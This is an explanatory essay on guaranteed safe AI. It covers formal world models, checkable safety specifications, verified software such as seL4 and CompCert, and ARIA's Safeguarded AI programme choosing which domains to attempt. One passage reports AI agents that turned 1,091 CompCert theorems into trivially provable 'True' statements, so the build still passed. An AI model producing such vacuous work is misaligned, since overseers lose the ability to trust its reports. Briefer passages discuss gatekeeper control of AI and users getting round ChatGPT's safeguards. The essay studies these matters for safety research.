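# Which real-world domains admit formal world models and checkable safety specifications

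## What are a formal world model and a checkable safety specification?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system, usually a computer program or a microchip, behaves as its designers specified. A proof covers every input that fits its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Since 2022 a group of computer scientists and AI researchers has proposed holding powerful AI systems to the same standard, so that an AI would act in the world only where a machine-checked proof shows that its actions stay within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. The paper is motivated partly by the record of testing, and notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although testers had examined it in detail for several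 months.

However, we can only prove theorems about a mathematical description of a power station or a hospital, and they apply to the real one only as far as the description is accurate. The proposals therefore need a description of the world that is precise enough to reason from, and an equally precise statement of what is acceptable in it. A tank of water can illustrate both.

### A tank, a valve and a proof

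In a simple example, a tank holds 100 litres. Water enters through a valve at no more than 3 litres a minute, and people draw water from the tank whenever they like. A controller reads the level once a minute. It shuts the valve if the level is 95 litres or more, and otherwise opens it or leaves it open.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of the possible states of a system's surroundings and of how they change with the system's actions. Here the system is the controller, its surroundings are the tank, and the state is a single number, the level x in litres. The controller has two actions, and the model needs one rule for each:

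- After "open", the level at any moment in the next minute lies between 0 and x + 3.
- After "shut", it lies between 0 and x.

Both ranges reach down to zero because the model sets no limit on how much water people draw.

A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of the others. For the tank, the specification is that x stays below 98 at all times. A controller can satisfy this completely, and a level of 40 litres satisfies it no better than a level of 97. Many AI systems instead learn to maximise a reward, which they can always try to increase. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be fully satisfied, because this relieves the pressure to optimise further.

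To prove this, suppose the level is below 98 litres at some check. If it is below 95, at most 3 litres enter before the next check, so the level stays below 95 + 3 = 98 for the whole minute. If it is 95 or more, the valve shuts and the level cannot rise, so it stays below 98. Either way, the level is below 98 at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to the minute after that. A tank that starts below 98 litres therefore stays below 98 forever.

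The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the specification in the world model. For the tank, a reader can do this by hand. For a controller with millions of learned parameters, finding a proof may take an enormous search, and the search program may be too complicated to trust. The search program doesn't have to be trusted if it produces a *certificate*, which is evidence for the guarantee in a form that a small, trusted program can check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, proposes leaving the search to powerful AI systems that nobody understands, since a false proof would fail the check. The checker can be very small; Dalrymple and colleagues mention a few hundred lines of code. For the tank, the certificate is the inequality x < 98. However that number was found, the checker only has to confirm that the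 level starts below 98 and that no permitted step can take it from below 98 to 98 or higher.

One could also verify the controller's program without a model of the tank, by proving that it outputs "shut" for every reading of 95 or more. That theorem covers only the program's inputs and outputs, so it would hold even if the controller were not connected to a tank. Proving anything about the water requires a rule that links the controller's output to the water level.

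The guarantee can fail if the real tank doesn't follow that rule. Suppose the level reaches 95 litres, the controller sends "shut", and the valve sticks open. At 3 litres a minute, the tank overflows 100 seconds later. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the level does not rise after "shut", so it no longer applies once the valve sticks. The engineer can add a second state variable to the model for whether the valve works. But then she can no longer prove x < 98, and she has to change either the tank (by adding a second valve, say) or the specification. A faulty gauge and rain coming in through the lid would each need their own addition to the model.

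### Probabilities, ranges and slack

The tank model contains no probabilities. Inflow may follow any pattern up to 3 litres a minute, and the proof holds for every such pattern. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, which means modelling something as a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A guarantee about a random inflow could rely on its average, but a nondeterministic inflow has no defined average, so the guarantee must hold even in the worst case.

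The stuck valve is a better candidate for probability. Suppose the manufacturer's records show one failure in 10,000 closings. If the valve closes once a day and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3.6 per cent. Now suppose the records come from a different climate, and the engineer can justify only a range, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Uncertainty that can't be given a single probability is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. She can still calculate with the whole range, which amounts to a set of probability distributions (a credal set). The verifier uses the worst distribution in the set. The true yearly risk may be as low as 0.4 per cent, but the verifier can guarantee only that it is no more than about 31 per cent.

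Dalrymple argues that we can't always escape this by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, not even a natural notion of "uniform". A version of the difficulty arises with the tank if the engineer knows only that the pipe delivers between 1 and 3 litres a minute. If every rate is equally likely, the chance of a rate above 2 litres a minute is one half. But she could express the same knowledge as the time the pipe takes to fill the empty tank, which lies between 33 and 100 minutes. If every filling time is equally likely, the chance of a rate above 2 litres a minute is one quarter.

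An *over-approximation* is a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, and usually more. If the pipe never delivers more than 2.6 litres a minute, a model with a limit of 3 is safe to reason from, because a proof about the model covers everything the real pipe can do. A model with a limit of 2 would not be safe. An engineer who is unsure therefore chooses a higher limit, but the higher the limit, the less useful the controller. With an inflow limit of 50 litres a minute, the controller has to shut the valve at 48 litres to keep the level below 98, which wastes half the tank. With a limit of 98 or more, it can never open the valve.

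A guarantee is *vacuous* if it is true but useless, because it permits almost no action or excludes almost no harm. A guarantee that holds only if the tank stays dry permits almost no action. A proof that the level in a 100-litre tank never passes 1,000 litres excludes almost no harm, since it is true however badly the controller behaves. Every domain has an over-approximation, since "anything can happen" is one. The hard part is finding one tight enough to let the system do something useful.

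### The 2024 definition and its scales

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier together produce. They attach three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
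- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

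The condition on the world model is the most demanding. The model can leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tank, but a stuck valve is clearly relevant to an overflow. The two-rule model of the tank leaves it out, so it doesn't meet the condition, even though the proof about it is correct.

In symbols, a world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Given a state from S and an action from A, it returns a set (the P) of probability distributions (the Δ) over what the system observes next and which state the world enters next. The Δ represents ordinary probability, and the P represents Knightian uncertainty. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For the tank, that number might be the lowest probability, across the set of distributions, that the level stays below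 98. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 and above.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a property proved over those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent for a day of running the tank and 59 per cent for a year. It is not obvious where a trustworthy value of ε would come from, since no proof inside the model can supply it.

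The paper also ranks possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The rankings do not measure how likely each is to be built successfully.

World models run from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2 a machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3 human experts have fully audited such models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that it omits detail but still covers every behaviour that could occur. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world, like a theorem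 that a particular sorting procedure puts any list in order.

Specifications are grouped into levels from 0 to 7. At level 2, people write the specification in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it. Level 3 specifications are hand-written formal statements of limited properties, such as "x stays below 98". Level 4 specifications are also logical formulas, but they use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. For example, the formula might be "no person is injured", with a trained network used to identify people. Level 6 specifications are comprehensive safety properties that people have written formally by hand, with great effort. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

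Verifiers are rated from level 0 to level 10, and most of the levels describe increasingly systematic testing. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. A level 8 verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that the probability is zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check.

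The proof about the tank is at level 10, but the tank's world model is harder to place. The paper puts hand-built models at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because nobody derived the two rules from physics, and a model that a competent engineer has looked over better fits the description of level 3. Either way, a high score on one scale cannot make up for a low score on another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is readable, but it covers only the simulator, which may differ from the real world in ways nobody has examined.

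### Where the proposal came from

In December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple posted a sketch called *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It followed Eric Drexler's idea of splitting an AI system into parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Dalrymple wanted to separate learning a world model and gathering people's wishes from planning, and planning from acting. He listed the hypotheses his plan depended on. One was that a world model could capture enough of the critical dynamics while humans still fully understood it. Another was that existential safety would be highly probable if the system kept a certain set of human-intelligible features all near zero. He expected a failed attempt to be "a flop rather than a catastrophe", because any false hypothesis would be discovered before deployment.

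The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took up the idea in 2024 as its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as director. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within agreed specifications, and to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. The paper on guaranteed safe AI appeared the same year and combined Dalrymple's agenda with similar ones, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had dropped the second phase of the programme's machine-learning strand because it had come to expect that many of the capabilities it meant to pay for would soon be developed without its funding. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, now directs the programme and has issued version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*.

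Anyone can see which quantity a model of a tank has to track and what the limit is. Critics and proponents disagree about whether an election, a market or a conversation also has state variables and limits that anyone could write down.

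## Where has formal verification already worked?

Formal verification has worked best on software, particularly the small programs that other programs rely on. People designed most of what a program interacts with, such as the programming language, the processor's instruction set or a message format. Each has a manual that researchers can turn into a world model.

### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which manages memory and decides which programs may communicate. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything that runs on top of it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give the costs. The Australian group that built seL4 needed two person-years to design and write it, which produced about 10,000 lines of C code. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof,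 or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. The group spent nine more person-years improving its proof tools.

The specification describes what the kernel should do in response to each request, and the proof shows that the C code does exactly that. The kernel therefore has no bugs such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, which attackers can exploit. The group then proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, that it can stop programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other, and that the compiled machine code does what the C code does. seL4 is still nearly as fast as a comparable unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206.

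CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into a processor's assembly language. A faulty compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert and proved it correct in about three person-years, with 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. Its world model consists of two formal descriptions, one of what C programs do and one of what assembly programs do. The theorem is that whenever compilation succeeds, any observable behavior of the assembly program is one the C program was allowed to have. The theorem does not cover C programs that break the rules of the language in ways that leave their behavior undefined by the C standard.

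Verifying seL4 took much more work than verifying CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, this is partly because a compiler's correctness can be stated in a sentence, whereas nobody can briefly state what a microkernel should do. A compiler also splits into stages. Leroy could prove each of CompCert's more than ten stages correct separately, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another.

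In 2011 John Regehr reported on Csmith, a tool that tests C compilers by feeding them random programs. It had found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in its model of the hardware and in its front end, which reads the program's text and which Leroy had not yet verified. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which had been proved correct, though it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested.

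### Helicopters and aircraft

The results on seL4 and CompCert led DARPA, the American defence research agency, to fund HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to build vehicles that attackers could not take over remotely. Its researchers practised on a small open-source quadcopter and then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

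The programme began by hiring a red team of professional hackers to attack the original vehicles. After six weeks with the source code and documentation, the team had found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, stop it responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in all, and proved three main things about it:

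- The software is memory safe, so attacks that read or overwrite the wrong part of memory do not work.
- It discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The red team had another six weeks with full access to the new code but failed to break in. A DARPA expert said the result was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

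The next round of tests was harder. Few manufacturers can afford to replace all their software, so the researchers put the critical code in one partition of seL4 and an ordinary Linux system, with a camera application, in another. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they never got out of the partition or disturbed the flight. They also failed against the Little Bird, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

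These tests are strong evidence against a deliberately limited threat, since the attackers knew everything about the design and had weeks to use it. Fisher and colleagues explain that HACMS assumed correct hardware and attackers without physical access. The theorem about valid messages covers only those that reach the quadcopter, because an enemy can still jam the radio. The three theorems concern only messages, memory and motor commands, so they didn't need a model of air or rotors, and a quadcopter with this software would still carry out an authenticated order to fly into a wall.

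Verifying a collision avoidance system requires a model of flight. ACAS X is an American system that warns pilots about approaching aircraft and advises them to climb or descend, using a very large table of advice computed in advance. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities modeled two aircraft by their distance apart, relative height and vertical speeds. The team proved under which conditions each piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart, provided that the pilot responds within certain limits. It then checked a version of the actual table and found cases where the advice did not meet these conditions.

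### Proofs about things that change continuously

The tank's controller took a reading once a minute, so the proof could proceed from one reading to the next. Engineers describe many physical systems with differential equations, which give the rate of change at every instant. Solving these equations for every possible starting point is usually impractical. A *barrier certificate*, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones, can make this unnecessary.

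Suppose x is a battery's temperature in degrees above that of the room. Charging heats the battery by h degrees a minute, where h can vary between 0 and 3 in any pattern, and the battery loses heat faster the hotter it is:

dx/dt = h − 0.1x

The battery starts no more than 20 degrees above the room's temperature, and 40 degrees or more is unsafe. A suitable barrier certificate is B(x) = x − 35. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, list three conditions that such a function has to meet, and we can check them for the battery one by one:

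- B is positive in every unsafe state. At 40 degrees it is 5, and it increases from there.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state. At 20 degrees it is −15, and lower temperatures make it more negative.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling. This happens only at 35 degrees, where the temperature changes by h − 3.5 degrees a minute. Since h is at most 3, the battery is cooling by at least half a degree a minute.

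The battery would have to warm past 35 degrees to reach 40, but it always cools at 35, so it never becomes unsafe, however the charging varies. We can show this without solving the equation. Any other barrier above 30 and below 40 would also work. A barrier at 25 would fail because strong charging can still heat the battery at that temperature.

A *Lyapunov function* can also show that a system settles down. Suppose the charger is off, so h = 0, and take V(x) = x². The chain rule gives dV/dt = 2x × (−0.1x) = −0.2x², which is negative unless x is zero, so V can only fall. A battery that starts 20 degrees above room temperature therefore never gets hotter, and it cools towards room temperature.

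With one variable the barrier is a point, so there is only one place to check. With two variables it is a curve, and with nine it is an eight-dimensional surface, every part of which needs checking. Testing ten values of each of nine variables would take a billion tests and still miss the states in between. A suitable function is also much harder to guess with more variables.

Researchers now train neural networks to find one. Usually, a network learns from sampled states to meet the three conditions, and a separate verifier then searches for states where it fails. Any state the verifier finds goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. They feed whole regions of states through the network and compute a range certain to contain every output. The training error depends on the worst value in that range, so an error of zero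 proves that the network meets the conditions.

The researchers tested this on 13 problems with two to nine variables, and it succeeded from all ten random starting points on each. It took an average of one second on one eight-variable problem, while FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the cycle of training and checking, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. However, the researchers had to match the network to the problem, and their simplest network failed every time on one of the two-variable problems.

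Much larger systems can be verified if they have a helpful structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The tank with its valve open is an example, because a higher level or a faster inflow never leads to a lower level later. They also require that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. To check a box-shaped region of states, it is then enough to check the corner where every variable is at its maximum, because if that corner leads to a safe state, so does every other state in the box.

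On a standard model of interacting species, the two older methods in the comparison handled two variables but failed to finish within 12 hours with three. The new method handled 100 variables in ten seconds. The largest example, a network of 13,659 oscillators connected according to a power-grid model, took about 13 minutes. Another example was a 1,000-variable model of freeway traffic density, which does not represent individual drivers.

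The jump from nine variables to 13,659 comes from assuming monotonicity, and many systems don't satisfy that assumption. For example, more predators usually mean fewer prey. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system may be able to do things the original can't, so a proof may fail even though the original is safe. Their method also learns about a system only by querying a simulator. Users therefore need other evidence that the system is monotone, and the resulting proof is about the simulator.

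### AI systems that write proofs

Proofs like seL4's have been rare mainly because they require so much human labour. Experts write them in proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which check every step. AI systems have recently become very good at this work.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the human proofs from its four core modules and asked the model to write new ones. The proof assistant checked each attempt and returned any errors, and the model could try again up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas (the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof) in about 380 hours, 79 per cent of them at the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about the standard libraries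 of the Rust programming language. Earlier systems for the Coq proof assistant had mostly proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they tried, on easier material.

The model does not seem to have memorised the published proofs. Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except where the proof was trivial, and it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean. I think the bigger qualification is that people had supplied the lemmas, because working out which 4,257 intermediate steps lead to the goal is much of the hard thinking.

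*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a group of AI agents that rewrote the CompCert compiler and its proof in Lean. CompCert had grown a good deal since Leroy's first version, and the part they translated had about 149,000 lines. The agents finished in about six weeks and proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. The compiler's design and the overall structure of its proof already existed, so this was less work than inventing them.

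*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which agents had to write both the software and the proof. It included 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, whether or not it also had to write the code. These tended to involve properties that depend on several parts of the program at once. The agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first building up the shared lemmas they needed.

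These results support Dalrymple's plan to leave the search for proofs to untrusted AI systems. In the Iris experiment, the model was wrong about one lemma 28 times without causing harm.

### Why the difficulty moves to the specification

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. When a proof took years, the experts writing it spent much of that time thinking about what they were proving, so they had many chances to notice a mistake in the statement. An AI system can prove thousands of statements in a few weeks, and most of them may never get that attention.

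When AI agents translated CompCert's theorems into Lean for a new version of the compiler, they reduced 1,091 of them to "True", which is trivially provable and unrelated to compilers. The software still built successfully. Wang and colleagues discovered the problem only because they had other agents compare the translation with the original before the main work on the proofs began. They could do this because a correct version already existed, which is usually not the case for new software.

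*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how easily people miss such errors. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, a problem simple enough for a first programming course. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the guarantee is vacuous, as in the tank example. The specification also needed to require that every element found in both lists appear in the result.

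Automatic checks can help find errors in specifications. Researchers found the empty-list error by changing the outputs in examples of correct behaviour and testing whether the specification rejected the changed examples. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But a specification can be satisfiable, consistent with every example, and still not what the user meant. For example, "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which is intended.

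TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, questions users efficiently by finding inputs on which candidate programs give different answers and asking which answer is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. This works because a developer can tell by looking whether a short list of numbers is right. She would find it much harder to judge whether a power company's conduct was acceptable, even in a single example.

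An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents look for a faster version of a program and a proof that it behaves identically to the original. They succeeded in many cases, although four of the applications got no faster overall. CompCert's theorem has the same form, since the C program is the specification for the assembly program. This approach preserves any mistakes in the original program, and it only works where an acceptable program already exists.

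### What the successes have in common

People designed nearly all of these systems, so they chose the variables and could list them. They could also change the design to make a proof easier. Fisher and colleagues recommend developing software and its proof together, because verifying finished software is harder. The HACMS researchers rewrote flight software in a new programming language that ruled out whole classes of error. Someone modelling a river or a disease can't redesign it to make a proof easier. The model of interacting species is the exception among the examples above, but its proof covers only the equations.

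The properties are also short, such as "the battery stays below 40 degrees" and "the aircraft discards unauthenticated messages", and the people involved agree on what they mean. Only seL4 has a long specification. Writing it added to the cost of the most expensive proof discussed here, but it still describes behaviour that seL4's designers were free to choose.

Finally, the successful projects kept the verified part small. HACMS protected the helicopter's flight controls by isolating the Linux system. The proof didn't require understanding what Linux would do, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain a powerful AI system. But the isolation only had to stop Linux from interfering with other software. It would be little protection against an AI system that caused harm through its permitted outputs, such as instructions to an operator.

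Even in software, attackers and accidents can get round a proof through something the model leaves out. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the operating system kernel's memory. The processors gave the results that their manuals promised, but the time they took revealed the secret data. A proof that a kernel's code contains no errors does not rule this out, because a model based on the manual usually leaves out time. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference changes the contents of a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to alter. Engineers can add timing and electrical interference to the model with some extra work, now that they are known to matter.

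## How do proponents choose which domains to attempt?

ARIA has given the most detailed answer, since it had money to spend and had to tell applicants what to propose. In the founding document of its programme, Dalrymple lists seven criteria for an early application:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to too large for today's methods.
- It is "known in principle", so the main difficulty is not a lack of scientific agreement or of good measurements.
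- It is "predictable in principle", so small errors about the starting state don't swamp the forecast.
- People need to trust the system highly, and they hesitate to adopt current AI because it is unreliable.
- The data contain no systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Automating the problem at full scale could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- Some existing method already handles large cases, however roughly or expensively, so there is something to compare the AI with.

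The criteria are meant to pick out domains where an attempt could succeed within a few years. A domain that fails them may still become feasible later.

Proponents look for domains with problems of different sizes, which lets a team find out how far its proofs scale. An engineer can match one generator's output to one village's demand on paper, but doing the same for a national grid with a million solar roofs is much harder. A team can start with the village and keep adding to it until the proofs become too slow.

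### What "known" and "predictable" mean

Dalrymple looks for domains that are difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts" or, less ideally, because the calculations take too long. Electricity grids fit well. Physicists worked out the laws of current in a network in the nineteenth century, and operators have meters all over the grid. Treating depression does not fit, because psychiatrists disagree about its causes and mostly measure it with questionnaires. More computing power and better proof search would help with the grid, but would do little for depression without a better theory or a better way to measure it.

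Predictability depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days the error would be about 100 degrees, so the forecast is useless long before then. A thermometer a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days. The water tank is much easier to predict, because a gauge that is wrong by one litre now makes the forecast wrong by about one litre later.

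A domain can meet one of these criteria without the other. Meteorologists understand the physics of weather well, but they can't forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead. Anaesthetists can predict what a general anaesthetic will do to a patient, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

Poor long-range predictability matters less if the controller can take new readings and correct itself. A grid operator who adjusts supply every few seconds doesn't need a forecast of next month's weather. Averages can also be predictable when details are not, which may be why Dalrymple includes climate and weather prediction among the areas to explore.

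Along with the criterion, he warns that even a model anyone can inspect has free parameters, and that in a model of crime or social outcomes, both the parameters and the structure can encode bias that is hard to notice. For example, suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one twice as much and make twice as many arrests there. A model fitted to arrest records will treat that district as more dangerous, and a planning system may send it even more patrols. A valid proof could still show that this plan is optimal relative to the model.

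### Five domains compared

Dalrymple names electricity balancing and clinical-trial optimisation as possible early demonstrations. His longer list of areas to explore includes infectious disease, with a focus on decision support. In 2024, ARIA mentioned macroeconomic modelling only as a possible use of its tools beyond the programme. ARIA did not score any of these areas against the seven criteria, so only the bottom row of this table gives its position, and all the other entries are inferences.

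| Criterion | Electricity balancing | Clinical-trial design | Epidemic response | Macroeconomic policy | Political advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Known in principle | Yes | Yes, for the statistics | Partly | No | No |
| Predictable in principle | Yes, for hours ahead | Yes, for error rates | For a few weeks | Weakly | No |
| Needs high trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
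| Bias absent or manageable | Yes | With care over who takes part | With care over who gets tested | Doubtful | No |
| Large economic value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to price |
| Existing method to compare | Grid operators' software | Standard trial designs | Epidemic models | Central banks' models | Human advisers, with no agreed score |
| **ARIA's position in 2024** | Possible early demonstration | Possible early demonstration | Area to explore | Possible use beyond the programme | Not on the list |

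These domains differ mostly in knowledge, predictability and bias. They hardly differ in the need for trust or in economic value, since a government would gain at least as much from safe economic policy as from a stable grid.

Clinical trials are better candidates for formal guarantees than one might expect, given that nobody knows in advance whether a new drug works. Because the designers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, they can calculate the chance that a drug with no effect will appear to work, without understanding the disease. This guarantee depends on the random assignment, which people created, just as they create software.

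The grid is also less self-contained than it appears in the table. Dalrymple points out that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic, so he wants models of different domains to fit together. A grid operator can avoid modelling the epidemic by allowing for a wide range of demand, but must then pay for more spare capacity.

I think the most important omission is that none of the seven criteria asks whether anyone can write the safety specification. Dalrymple's own example of a specification limits the probability that an AI harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Roughly, for some small limit ε:

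P(harmed if the AI acts, and unharmed if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Engineers can simulate what happens if a grid controller does nothing. For a central bank, leaving interest rates alone is also a policy, and nobody can observe the economy that would have followed from a different choice. Someone would also have to decide whether a person who loses a job while prices fall for everyone else counts as harmed. ARIA nevertheless funds a project called "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society", one of six it lists on how its tools fit into society. The title suggests that ARIA doesn't think adequate models exist yet.

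### Eight examples, mostly without models

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of what guaranteed safe AI might do, each with a specification and a world model, and say they range from nearly practical to not yet realised. The table grades each specification and world model, also by inference, as either written formally, at least for simple cases, or only named in the paper.

| Example | Specification | World model |
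|---|---|---|
| Translating code, such as C into Rust | Exists for simple programs | Exists for simple programs |
| Self-driving cars | Partly exists, as ranked formal rules | Partly exists, as programs that describe traffic scenarios |
| Household robots | Named | Named |
| Medical diagnosis | Named | Named |
| Managing a data centre | Named, though a cap on computing would be easy to formalise | Named, though people designed most of the parts |
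| Rewriting old software without bugs | Exists where the old program can serve as the specification | Named |
| Screening DNA orders | Named | Named |
| Stabilising the climate | Named | Simulators exist, but without proof that they cover the real climate |

For code translation, the specification is that the new program must do the same thing as the original and must not have certain kinds of security flaw. The world model is a description of the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. Researchers have handled some simple languages this way, but the general problem remains open.

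The self-driving car example also cites working tools, including Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenarios. But the example's world model is supposed to include people's preferences and objectives, which are much harder to write down than the width of a road.

In the medical example, the world model is "a model of the human body", and the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment. No system could fully satisfy this specification, because even a perfect doctor can't always tell apart two diseases with the same symptoms. A narrower rule, such as never recommending a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy, would be easier to check.

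DNA screening shows how much the wording of a specification can matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, a program can compare each order with it. The paper's full example requires the AI to reject any sequence that could help produce something harmful, including things nobody has seen before. Meeting that requirement takes a model of how molecular structure causes disease. The researchers concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

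In the most ambitious example, an AI would propose geoengineering that "verifiably" stabilises the climate without harming ecosystems. There are many climate models, but a proof would also need a definition of a healthy ecosystem, which the paper doesn't give.

### What the first teams delivered

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase of applications. It planned an £8.4 million second phase for about a year later.

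One of the first teams, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes, modelled them mathematically with the University of Oxford and others, and created artificial data for experiments.

HASH drafted several possible uses in some detail. In one, an AI reroutes or pauses shipments of medicine that have to stay within a temperature range, such as 2 to 8 degrees. The world model covers the conditions on each stage of the journey, the alternative routes, how heat degrades the product and where replacement stock is available. The safety criteria vary a lot in how easy they would be to formalise:

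- The system must never allow delivery of a product that has failed its temperature assessment or is still waiting for one. This is easy to check if the records are accurate.
- It must always correctly detect when a product gets too warm or too cold. No proof about software can guarantee this if a thermometer is broken.
- It must meet overall business and patient needs when it redirects products. Somebody would first have to say how to weigh one patient's needs against another's.

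The interviews also suggest that supply chains are less "known in principle" than they look from outside. Experts keep many decision rules in their heads, planning systems use inaccurate production times, and customs delays vary widely between countries. Much of this could be fixed by interviewing the experts and timing the machines. But HASH expects the path to guaranteed AI to start with supporting tools, such as systems that collect data on suppliers and warn of problems.

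HASH's first year therefore produced models and designs, but certified control of a real supply chain was still some way off. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, told ARIA (2026) that progress over the next year would mean moving on from technical foundations. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page lists another project from this phase, with the drug company AstraZeneca, that runs until November 2027.

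### Why ARIA changed course

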